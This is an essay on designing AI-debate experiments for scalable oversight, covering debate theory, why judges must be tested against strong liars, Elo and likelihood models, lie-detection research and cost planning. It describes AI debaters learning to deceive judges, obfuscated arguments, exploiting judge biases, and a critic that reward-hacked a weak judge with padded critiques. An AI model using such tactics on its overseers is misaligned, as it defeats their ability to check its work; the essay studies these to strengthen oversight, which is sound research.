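# Testing AI debate: why judges must be measured against debaters who argue and lie well

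## What a debate experiment is meant to measure

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who is less knowledgeable or less capable than the debaters, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) with a human judge in mind, but many later experiments used a weaker AI model as the judge. In machine learning, "debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. Those methods have no judge and, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, are meant to improve the models' own reasoning.

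Debate is a zero-sum game in which one debater wins exactly when the other loses. The debaters are rewarded only for winning, whether or not they tell the truth. The hope is that telling the truth will still help them win, because a lie gives the opponent something to expose. Irving and colleagues' central claim was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treated whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

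The running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. The judge doesn't need to hear about prices or flight times, because Alice would have raised one of those instead if it were a decisive objection to Bali. The transcript follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and it is evidence about the rest of the tree only if each debater made the best argument available at every step.

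In the proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, on questions where they already know the truth. The debater assigned the true answer is called honest and the one assigned the false answer dishonest, whatever they say in the debate. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the true answer. Irving and colleagues justified forcing one side to lie by arguing that if the honest side wins against any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to optimal play would become honest.

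### What the theory promises, and to whom

The 2018 paper supports the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class called P. If a single adviser may hand it a proposed solution to check, it can settle the problems in NP, those whose positive answers have a proof that is quick to verify. Now let an opponent reply to the adviser, let the adviser reply to the opponent, and so on. The judge's verdict under best play then answers a question of the form

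$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

In words, the problem for question q is whether there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which H says yes. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, this form covers all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in turn-limited Go. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play in debate solves it.

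Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check a claim that is too large to verify directly. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a million. The judge can test one number for primality but not a million of them, so it asks Alice for the count in the lower half of the range, which determines the count in the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after twenty rounds one number remains, which the judge tests.

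If Bob can't tell which half is wrong, he has to guess right twenty times in a row, a chance of about one in a million. Alice can keep her error in one half at every split, and if Bob ever challenges the other half, he is disputing a true count that she can defend to the end. Even a judge who made no mistakes would therefore endorse the false total almost every time.

That is why the theorem covers only optimal debaters. Its "there is" and "for every" range over all possible moves, including those that no actual debater would find. In an interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that the argument "leans a whole lot on debaters being very strong". His example was a debater who claims that there are no black swans. If one exists and the opponent is too weak to find it, the false claim stands. Training is also not guaranteed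 to produce optimal debaters. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, acknowledged that training by self-play had worked well for Go but came with no theoretical guarantee.

Theorists have since relaxed some of the assumptions. In "doubly-efficient" debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of transcript bits a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Both results still assume that debaters make the right move whenever they have one.

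### Irving and Askell's question

The year after the proposal, Irving and Amanda Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), set out the question an experiment would have to answer: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The language models of the time could not hold such a debate, so they suggested that people play both debaters and the judge. Models can now debate, but the question is the same. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had the model Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides before human judges.

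The word "winning" is important because the honest side might usually win when debaters are picked at random, while more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully to the same judge. The experiment would show only how those particular debaters fare, which is of little use to someone who plans to train AI systems to win. Irving and Askell proposed training the debaters, letting them practise against each other and keeping those who win most. They admitted that even then they couldn't be completely certain that no better strategy exists.

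Later in the essay, Irving and Askell wrote that the experiment has an "inner/outer optimization structure", because it aims to measure how well a judge performs when the debaters perform well. The inner step makes the debaters as good as possible at winning before a given judge on a given task. The outer step measures the judge with those debaters, then tries to improve the judge or the rules. This takes time and money, because a change of task may force the experimenter to find new debaters or retrain the old ones. The inner step may also fail because people lack the skill or willingness to debate well. Irving and Askell thought this most harmful when it affects only lying, since the honest side may beat someone who dislikes lying or has never practised it, but might not beat a trained AI system. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports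 a related imbalance in current models.

### The two steps as a formula

Irving and Askell described the structure in words. In symbols, let V(j, h, d) be the chance that judge j picks the truth when the honest debater plays strategy h and the dishonest debater plays strategy d. Judge accuracy in an actual experiment estimates V for the one pair of strategies that the debaters happened to use. The quantity of interest is

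$$W(j) = \max_h \min_d V(j, h, d)$$

W is the judge's accuracy when the honest debater does everything possible to lead the judge to the truth and the dishonest debater does everything possible to prevent it. If both may randomise over a finite set of strategies, von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it doesn't matter which of them optimises first. The inner step searches for h and d, and the outer step compares judges, or sets of rules, by the resulting W. The estimate of W will be too high if the dishonest debater doesn't lower the judge's accuracy as far as possible, and too low if the honest debater doesn't raise it as far as possible.

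The judge appears inside the inner search, so the best h and d depend on j. Two imaginary judges and two ways of lying are enough to see it:

| Judge accuracy against | A padded, wordy argument | A forged quotation | The better lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 55% | 90% | 55% |
| Judge B | 90% | 60% | 60% |

A liar who has practised on judge A will pad their arguments. Against that liar, judge B scores 90% and seems far better than A. A liar who had practised on B would forge quotations instead, and the gap between the judges would shrink to five points. Irving and Askell mentioned the extra work of preparing new debaters when the task changes. Strictly, changing the judge requires the same work.

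A debater much like the wordy liar has appeared in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, which they kept fixed, acted as judge. The critic's reward rose as the judge rejected more solutions, whether or not they were correct. In early runs the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. A word limit fixed this but somewhat restricted what the critic could explain. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the debaters learned to exploit it faster, but a change to the rules made up for the loss by adding a round in which the solver answered the critique.

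The 2018 paper contains a small experiment that is unusually close to the formula. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one of them arguing for the true digit. Irving and colleagues held the judge fixed and picked every move by computer search, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move and full access to the judge. For each image they tried all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded, which is almost literally the minimum over d. Judge accuracy was 88.9%, and it fell to 74.4% when they dropped the rule that the liar must name the false digit in advance. Comparing these two figures is an outer step, because it compares two rules with near-optimal debaters under each. The successful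 lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels and so could never show the judge a gap where an 8 would have a stroke. Debates in ordinary language can't be searched this thoroughly, so most of the work in testing them is the inner step.

W scores only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that debaters can reach a correct verdict by many different true arguments, and that they can shape what else the judge comes to believe by choosing and ordering those arguments. An experiment built on V will not detect this influence.

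"Inner" and "outer" here describe one optimisation nested in another and are unrelated to inner and outer alignment. In the UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outer alignment means that the training objective rewards the right behaviour, and inner alignment means that the resulting system pursues that objective.

### Consultancy, self-play and cross-play

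A judge's accuracy in debate means little without a baseline. One baseline is the judge's accuracy with no help. Another is the judge's accuracy under consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and faces no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) set up the form that later studies adopted, in which the judge may question the expert. Consultancy imitates ordinary training from human feedback, where a person rates one model's output and nobody points out its flaws.

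Consultancy is a harsh condition for the judge. Suppose the expert is assigned the true answer half the time and the false one half the time, and persuades the judge with probability p when the answer is true and q when it is false. Judge accuracy is then ½p + ½(1 − q), or ½ + ½(p − q). If the expert argues equally well for both answers, the judge is right half the time, however persuasive the arguments are. In the experiment of Carro and colleagues, people were right 51.25% of the time before a consultancy and 48.75% after it. Any gain in accuracy from consultancy to debate comes from adding an opponent.

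The other two terms are self-play, which means debates between copies of one debater, and cross-play, which means debates between different debaters. Irving and colleagues favoured self-play because it matches the two sides in strength; a much stronger debater can tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Cross-play shows which debater is stronger. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) used cross-play to measure a model's skill, by its win rate against other saved versions from its training. They measured judge accuracy on self-play debates, where it rose by four percentage points after training. Identical copies are equal in general ability, but the copy arguing for the false answer may not be as good at lying as the other is at telling the truth.

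### Amplification and the threshold

How W(j) should vary with the judge is an open question. Irving and Askell conjectured that debate acts as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once the bias is exposed would reason better with the honest debater's help. A judge who gladly accepts whatever confirms their bias would get more of it from a debater who has learned that this wins. If so, debate would work only for judges above some threshold of ability.

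They did not put much weight on the threshold model, which they called "only intuition", and gave two ways it could be wrong. The intermediate region might be very large, or the threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether people are above or below the threshold, if one exists. An experiment with weak debaters would hide the answer, because a judge below the threshold looks sound when the liar never finds the judge's bias.

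Recent results fit this picture loosely at best. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .068). The two models started at nearly the same accuracy and moved in opposite directions, so if there is a threshold, a judge's unaided accuracy does not seem to predict whether the judge is above it. The debaters were also given only instructions and not trained against these judges, so the figures estimate V for one pair of strategies, and W could be much lower.

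There is some direct evidence of the kind of weakness a trained liar would look for. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges left 196 written responses to debates in which one debater used a biased argument, and in 121 of them, or 62%, the judge had sided with that debater. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving separated random error in human judgment from systematic error. Consulting people often enough can average out random errors but not systematic ones, so a safety argument has to deal with those in some other way.

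## How weak debaters, and weak liars above all, mislead

If a judge picks the true answer in eighty debates out of a hundred, the judge may be good, or the dishonest debaters may have argued badly. A low score is just as ambiguous, because honest debaters may have argued a winning case badly. When both debaters are weak, the measured accuracy can be too high or too low, depending on which debater falls further short of their best.

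In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell worried mainly that an experiment might make a method appear to work when it does not, a concern they called "one sided." The opposite error could lead researchers to abandon a usable method, but this one could lead a developer to rely on a judge whom its own systems have learned to fool. Weak lying produces this more worrying error. Language models can also lie badly, as GPT-4 did when it acted as a consultant in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

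### The size of the error

The Elo scale, best known from chess, gives a rough idea of how large these errors can be. Every player has a rating, and only the gap between two ratings affects the chance of winning. If the honest debater's rating is g points above the dishonest debater's, the honest side wins with probability

$$P(g) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g/400}}$$

P(g) is also the expected judge accuracy. The ratings and probabilities in this example and the three that follow it are invented for illustration.

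Suppose that when both debaters argue as well as possible, arguing for the truth gives a debater a 100-point advantage with a certain judge. The honest side then wins 64% of the time, and this is the win rate the experimenter wants to know. The table shows the win rate the experimenter would measure with weaker debaters.

| Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Gap | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
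| Full strength | Full strength | 100 | 64% |
| Full strength | 150 points below | 250 | 81% |
| 150 points below | Full strength | −50 | 43% |
| 150 points below | 150 points below | 100 | 64% |
| 50 points below | 150 points below | 200 | 76% |
| 150 points below | 50 points below | 0 | 50% |

The judge is the same in every row. An experimenter who saw 81% would probably recommend this judge, and one who saw 43% would conclude that debate makes the judge worse than a coin toss.

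In the fourth row, two equally poor debaters give the right answer because their weaknesses cancel. They cancel because the model is additive and the truth is worth the same 100 points at every level of skill. Real debates may not behave that way. If they did, experimenters would need only well-matched debaters, not strong ones.

More skilled debaters might make it easier or harder for the truth to win. Michael and colleagues expected that as debaters improve, and as judges learn how good they are, a judge could come to treat an unrefuted claim as proven. A weak opponent's failure to refute a claim is much weaker evidence that it is true. But the same paper also describes obfuscated arguments, in which the liar builds a case from so many small steps that neither debater can confidently identify the wrong one, although both know the conclusion is false. A clumsy liar may not be able to construct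 such an argument.

In self-play, copies of one debater argue against each other with the same rating, so the additive model predicts that judge accuracy stays flat as the debater improves. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found instead that more persuasive debaters led to higher judge accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found a marginal increase on questions about a text that the judge could not see. On questions without a hidden text, the debaters differed less in rating and judge accuracy varied less. In these experiments, equal weakness on both sides seems to have made the judge look somewhat worse. That might not hold for debaters trained to win. The second paper used differences between existing models as a proxy for such training.

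### Comparing two judges

Irving and Askell hoped that comparisons would be more reliable than absolute figures. They reasoned that if debate under certain rules is found to lead to the truth, that finding may not hold for more advanced AI systems, but a finding that one set of rules is reliably better than another is more likely to hold. The same hope could apply to comparisons between judges.

Weak liars can also spoil a comparison between judges. Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time against weak liars and 60% against strong ones, while judge B is right 80% of the time against weak liars and 75% against strong ones. An experimenter who tested them with weak liars would choose A, which scores ten points higher, even though B scores fifteen points higher against strong liars. The experiment would look fair, because both judges face the same debaters and the liars have not practised on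 either judge.

The liar's improvement cuts the honest side's lead by about 311 Elo points with judge A, but by only 50 with judge B. If both leads shrink at a steady rate as the liar improves, the two judges are equally accurate, at about 77%, when the liar is a little over halfway from weak to strong. An experimenter who uses weaker liars than that will pick the wrong judge. The ranking is reliable only if better lying helps about equally with both judges, or if the gap between the judges is too large for the difference to matter. Repeating the comparison with stronger liars would show whether that gap is shrinking.

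Irving and Askell found a way of judging that would behave like judge A in a prototype game they built, in which two people argue about whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can draw rectangles on the picture, but the judge sees only the rectangles and, at the end, one pixel revealed by each debater. In informal play the honest side usually won. The judge could also ask each debater to spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible. A person inventing a cat may struggle to keep up with someone who is looking at a dog. A judge who used this trick would look excellent in a trial with human debaters, but could lose the whole advantage against an AI system that invents details as fast as it reports them. Irving and Askell said the trick ruined the game in the honest player's favour, and they were wary of running the full experiment without a more careful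 design.

### How much an honest win shows

A win for the honest side should raise our confidence in the judge only if the win was more likely with a good judge than with a bad one. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of the result if the judge is good, divided by its probability if the judge is bad. If the ratio is 1, the result is no evidence about the judge.

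Let the honest side win with probability 0.9 if the judge is good. If the judge is bad, let it win with probability 0.2 against strong liars and 0.8 against weak ones. An experimenter who thinks there is a 70% chance that the liars are weak should calculate

$$\frac{0.9}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.9}{0.62} \approx 1.5$$

If careful preparation lowers the chance that the liars are weak to 10%, the denominator falls to 0.26 and the ratio rises to about 3.5. After the same win, someone who started with even odds that the judge is good would be 59% confident of it in the first case and 78% confident in the second.

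Holding more debates with the same liars may not compensate for the chance that they are weak. If the 0.8 in the example were 0.9, weak liars would lose as often before a bad judge as before a good one. A long run of honest wins would then rule out a bad judge facing strong liars, but not a bad judge facing weak ones. However many debates the experimenter ran, the likelihood ratio could not exceed one divided by the probability that the liars are weak. That ceiling is about 1.4 when the probability is 70% and 10 when it is 10%. With the original 0.8, a very long run would eventually tell the two judges apart, but only because the example gives the exact win rates, which a real experimenter would not know. At some point, improving the liars is a better use of the budget than running more debates.

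### When to believe a failure

Irving and Askell suggested that a negative result "might be easier to believe" than a positive one. They expected alignment to become harder as AI systems advance, so a method that already fails with current debaters has little chance of working with more advanced ones.

The numbers above support them. The honest side loses with probability 0.1 if the judge is good, and with probability 0.38 if the judge is bad and the liars are probably weak. A loss is therefore 3.8 times as likely with a bad judge as with a good one, while a win is 1.5 times as likely with a good judge as with a bad one. A loss to weak liars is stronger evidence against the judge, because a judge who falls for a clumsy lie will presumably fall for a skilful one.

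But that calculation assumes the honest debater is strong. Suppose the honest debater is as likely to be weak as strong, and that a weak one loses 60% of the time before a good judge and 70% before a bad one. The honest debater then loses with probability 0.35 before a good judge and 0.54 before a bad one. The ratio drops to about 1.5, so the failure is no stronger as evidence than the success was.

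This happened in one of Irving and Askell's informal trials. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson who was present throughout picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who didn't know what the judge was thinking, never corrected an easy mistake. Someone who saw only the verdict might have concluded that laypeople cannot judge such debates. In the next trial, on a different question, the judge could interrupt and ask for explanations, and everyone who judged it identified the liar. Two informal debates can't show that the change of rules made the difference, but the first is a good reason to check how well the honest debater argued before blaming the judge.

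### Liars and judges in lie-detection research

Psychologists who study lie detection have also asked whether catching a person's lie depends more on the liar or on the judge. In their standard experiment, volunteers called senders make true and false statements, and other volunteers judge which are which. Nobody argues against the senders, so the experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the false ones. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the formula for consultancy gives the same accuracy, ½ + ½(0.61 − 0.53) = 0.54.

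Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, distinguished two explanations for such poor results. Judges may rely on the wrong signs, or liars may give few signs worth relying on. If the second explanation is right, even an excellent judge would do little better than an average one watching the same liars. Comparing how much judges differ from each other with how much liars do gives some evidence about which explanation is right.

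Bond and DePaulo studied these differences in a second meta-analysis, covering 247 samples with 12,704 judges and 6,060 senders. Law, Jackson and colleagues summarise the results in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018). After correcting for measurement error, Bond and DePaulo found almost no differences in judges' ability. Judges who did well with truthful senders did no better than others with lying ones (the correlation was −0.09). A judge's success with some senders also hardly predicted success with the rest. The estimated coefficient of internal consistency was 0.13, while researchers usually want about 0.70. The coefficient was 0.67 for how easily judges could read a given sender and 0.75 for how believable a sender seemed.

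O'Sullivan, and separately Pigott and Wu, commented on this work, and Bond and DePaulo replied to both in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008). Researchers still disagree about whether a few exceptional judges exist. Law and colleagues note that some studies found members of the US Secret Service, a handful of law enforcement agents and clinical psychologists beat chance, while other researchers attribute those results to statistical or methodological artefacts.

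Law and colleagues expected differences in people's ability to read voices and faces to emerge when judges couldn't rely on words, so they asked English-speaking psychology students to judge twelve German speakers whom the students couldn't understand. No such differences emerged, and a second study with 117 native German speakers as judges gave the same result. In both studies, the people being judged affected the outcome more than the judges did.

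The contrast is easiest to see when the same people play both roles. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) reanalysed 19,348 usable judgments from an experiment in which fifty people each answered eight questions, lying about half the time, and judged one another's answers. Average accuracy was 55%, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points across senders and three across judges. Each judge made about 390 judgments, so luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across judges, and very little of the three-point spread can reflect ability.

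The three researchers then simulated smaller experiments by sampling from these data. When each experiment had 500 judgments in total, the results had a standard deviation of 6.2 points with one sender and 500 judges, and 3.2 points with 500 senders and one judge. An experiment with hundreds of judges and a single liar mostly gives a precise measurement of that liar. To keep results within ten points of the average, the researchers recommended at least 20 senders with 50 judges.

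Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, attributes the 54% figure to "a few transparent liars". He argues that most people lie fairly well, and that how honest they seem has little to do with how honest they are. A small minority lie so badly that they usually give themselves away, which raises average accuracy just above chance. If judges were always right about these transparent senders and guessed at random about everyone else, only 8% of senders would need to be transparent to produce 54%. If a debate experiment included a few such people as debaters, its judge would beat chance, but would lose that entire advantage once selection or training removed them.

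Others have attributed even more importance to the sender. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* cites a finding that senders' demeanour explained up to 98% of the variance in detection accuracy. But many experiments cannot distinguish a person who lies badly from a single bad lie. Volz and colleagues (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, tried to separate the two using videos of 80 students and staff at Miami University. Each speaker told one truth and one lie about a person they liked, and another truth and lie about a person they disliked (Young, 2023, *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?*). Almost 3,000 judges each watched 16 statements. They were right about 51% of the time, believing 71% of the truths and 69% of the lies.

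Volz and colleagues found no support for the claim that accuracy depends on the sender. Individual messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, and most of that came from whether the message was true, because judges tended to believe whatever they heard. Differences between judges explained less than 0.01%. Some speakers seemed slightly more sincere than others, but this tends to have little effect on overall accuracy, because a judge who believes a speaker more often will accept more of that speaker's lies as well as more of the truths. The speakers were all young adults, many of them psychology students, and none had been trained for months to deceive these particular judges. A more varied group might have included better and worse liars.

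If Volz and colleagues are right, the same person may tell a convincing lie on one question and a weak one on the next, so recruiting gifted liars is not enough. An experimenter would have to look for the best lie on each question, as the 2018 digit experiment did by trying all nine false digits.

Levine and Volz's group largely agree about judges, but their evidence comes from people who watch strangers and have little or nothing to check. Levine and his co-authors caution that the 54% average does not show that people are poor lie detectors outside such experiments. Levine says that in everyday life most lies come to light later, through a confession or other evidence. Hearing someone questioned makes judges believe that person more without improving their accuracy, but well-chosen questions do improve it. Law and colleagues mention research in which analysing the content of statements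 raised accuracy to 71%. In a debate, the opponent has every reason to supply evidence and ask awkward questions, so judges may well differ more there than they do when watching a video. There is a hint of this in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the accuracy of two model judges moved in opposite directions.

According to *Deceptively simple*, journal articles on lie detection usually describe their lies only briefly and rarely publish examples, apparently on the assumption that all lies are equally good. Few studies have measured how well their participants lie. A debate experiment that reports only judge accuracy has the same problem. Readers would also need transcripts and separate ratings for the honest and dishonest sides to tell whether high accuracy came from a good judge or a bad liar.

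## Planning the experiment: task, judge and cost

Before training a good liar, the experimenter has to decide what the liar will lie about, under which rules and to whom. If any of these changes later, the training may be wasted. Practice at misdescribing photographs teaches a debater little about lying in mathematics. A debater who wins by writing at length needs another way to win once there is a word limit. A liar who has practised on one judge may not fool another, as with the two imaginary judges, one of whom fell for padding and the other for forged quotations.

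It is hard to get the rules right at the first attempt. Kenton and colleagues learned that their critic needed a word limit after training it without one, and then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They now think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless some such rule restrains them. Short pilot runs are the most efficient way to find out which rules are needed. The rules are best fixed before preparing the debaters whose results will count, since debaters from the pilot will have practised under different rules.

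A rule that saves time can also make the debaters perform worse. In one informal expert debate, Irving and Askell let the debaters take back moves to find the best possible transcript, and the debate took many hours. In another, they banned taking back moves, mostly to save time, and the debaters went off on several tangents before they reached their central disagreement. The ban made the transcript less likely to contain each side's best moves.

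### Nine criteria for a task

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell listed nine things they wanted from a task. The table compares their prototype, the single-pixel game, with that list. In the game, debaters argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel of it.

| Criterion | Does the single-pixel game meet it? |
|---|---|
| The experimenter knows the true answer | Yes, it is obvious from the photograph |
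| The false answer is plausible | Yes, to someone who sees at most two pixels |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Yes, only they see the photograph |
| A full proof is longer than the debate allows | Yes, it would be a huge list of pixels |
| The judge can check some facts | Yes, the revealed pixels |
| There are no tells | No, the judge can easily force them |
| There is enough data | Yes for questions, since any photograph will do |
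| The task tests a known bias (optional) | Not obviously |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | No |

Askell presented an earlier list in a 2018 talk. She described five requirements as "pretty essential": a verifiable answer, a plausible false answer, available evidence, debaters who know more than the judge, and a task that doesn't rely on the tells of human liars. She considered having enough data less essential, and her list did not include the length of a full proof.

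The false answers must be plausible, because even the best liar will lose when defending an absurd one, and a poor judge will then look as good as an excellent one. Carro and colleagues built their false statements on broader misconceptions. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will readily accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually constrained an existing market. They wrote a hundred pairs of statements like this about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They also required the dishonest debater to argue consistently from the misconception. Without that rule, models trained to be truthful might have drifted into saying much the same thing as the honest side.

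Another way to find plausible falsehoods is to look for questions on which experts disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment in which two expert models answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the models disagreed. For each of these, at least one capable model had arrived at a false answer without being told to. But this method also selects questions that the experts find hard, so the honest debater may argue badly, and if both experts are wrong, neither debater argues for the truth.

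The single-pixel game fails the sixth criterion, no tells. In Irving and Askell's published example, the honest debater says the animal is a dog and outlines a long, floppy ear. The liar outlines a smaller part of the same ear, which looks like a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater answers that the cat's head would then be where the picture shows brick. The liar claims that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks, the honest debater points out that there would be a visible edge, and the liar resigns. The liar loses because the photograph contradicts the lie, and it would also contradict an AI system telling the same lie.

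The judge could skip all of this by using the 15-second naming trick, which catches human liars only because they invent details slowly. Irving and Askell suggested reducing tells by showing judges a finished transcript, which hides pauses and tone of voice, but the transcript would still show that the liar's list was shorter. The rules would have to forbid timed questions or give both sides unlimited time.

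The opponent matters when a full proof is too long to fit in the debate. Irving and Askell considered debates about gambles, such as whether to take $2 for certain or a 40% chance of $1 and otherwise $3. The gamble is worth $2.20 on average, and an honest debater who can show this in one line leaves the liar with little to say. In the single-pixel game, the honest debater can't list every pixel and has to pin the liar down to smaller and smaller regions. If each exchange halves the region in dispute, it takes twenty exchanges to reduce a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to one pixel. Skill matters here because a debater who picks the wrong region to dispute will run out of time.

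At the other extreme, the judge has nothing to check. Irving and Askell give the example of a debate about a coin toss that both debaters saw and the judge did not. Either debater can say "heads" with equal conviction, so the judge can only guess, however well they argue. In Irving and Askell's debate about quantum computing, each debater could truthfully cite one sentence from Wikipedia, but not from a page that directly discussed the question. The judge could rely on the cited sentences but still needed the debaters to explain why they mattered.

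The experimenter needs questions that are hard but whose answers are known, and these two requirements conflict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same conflict in choosing tasks for training, where ordinary human feedback already works well if a task is too simple, and training never gets started if it is too complex for current systems. *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives recent examples of problem sets that failed one requirement or the other. The researchers abandoned three sets of mathematics and programming problems, including APPS and OMNI-Math, because too many of the answers marked as correct were wrong. They ruled out several others, including ZebraLogic and HumanEval+, because their models had already mastered them.

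### A judge who lacks information or one who lacks ability

Experimenters commonly put the judge at a disadvantage in one of two ways. The first is to hide information from the judge, as in debates on QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters read the text, and the judge sees only the parts they quote. The second is to show the judge everything but use a judge less capable than the debaters.

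Hiding the text doesn't impair the judge's reasoning, which makes the result easier to interpret. But as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, future AI systems will probably also reason and persuade better than the people who supervise them. Using a weak model as the judge reproduces more of that gap, but the model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. The gap between a weak model and a strong one may also differ from the gap between people and a superhuman system.

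Whether the judge can see the text affects what a good result means. When the judge can't see it, a debater may help just by finding the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the text, which suggests that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking arguments more carefully.

Small differences in what the judge can see and do may reverse a finding. Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY questions, while Michael and colleagues found a clear improvement on the same questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that Michael and colleagues attributed their different result to three changes: their judges couldn't read the story at all, could question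 the debaters, and decided when the debate should end. Because all three changed at once, the comparison can't show which of them mattered, but an experiment that varies the rules and the judge's access separately could.

When the judge sees everything, debaters who are better at the task don't always help it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debates in which a critic could either accept or reject a proposed solution. In one pairing, the debating model solved 73.7% of the programming problems by itself and the judge solved 65.2%, and debate helped the judge. In another, the gap was wider (65.2% and 52.0%), but debate made no difference. The three pairings that benefited differed from the two that didn't in whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could, and whether the judge then checked the critic's claims instead of just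 summarising them.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers say that their test does not directly apply to debates with assigned sides. The test is still a cheap check to run before paying for training. If the debaters can't recognise a wrong answer any better than the judge can, the honest debater will have little to tell the judge.

An experiment in which the judge lacks only information is a sensible place to start, because it is clear what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. But drawing conclusions about supervising more capable systems requires at least one task on which the judge has all the information and still struggles.

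### A cost model

Call each combination of a task, a set of rules and a judge a cell. If every cell needs its own debaters, the total cost is

$$C = T \times R \times J \times (P + n \times c)$$

where T, R and J are the numbers of tasks, rule sets and judges, P is the cost of preparing debaters for one cell, n is the number of verdicts per cell and c is the cost of one verdict. Here J counts types of judge, such as trained laypeople or a particular model, and not individual people.

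In an invented example, an experiment with 3 tasks, 2 rule sets and 2 types of judge has 12 cells, one for each combination. Each cell needs 400 hours of practice and 256 verdicts. Each verdict takes a judge half an hour, so judging takes 128 hours per cell. The whole experiment needs 4,800 hours of practice and 1,536 hours of judging, or 6,336 hours in total. If people hold the measured debates live, each verdict also takes half an hour from each of the two debaters, which raises the 128 hours per cell to 384.

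Preparation takes most of the hours, so the total depends more on the number of cells than on the number of verdicts. Adding a third type of judge creates six new cells and takes another 3,168 hours. Doubling the verdicts in all twelve original cells adds less than half as many hours.

The main way to save is to use the same debaters in several cells. The table shows the total if their skills carry over completely.

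| Skills carry over | Practice (hours) | Judging (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4,800 | 1,536 | 6,336 |
| Between judges | 2,400 | 1,536 | 3,936 |
| Between judges and rule sets | 1,200 | 1,536 | 2,736 |
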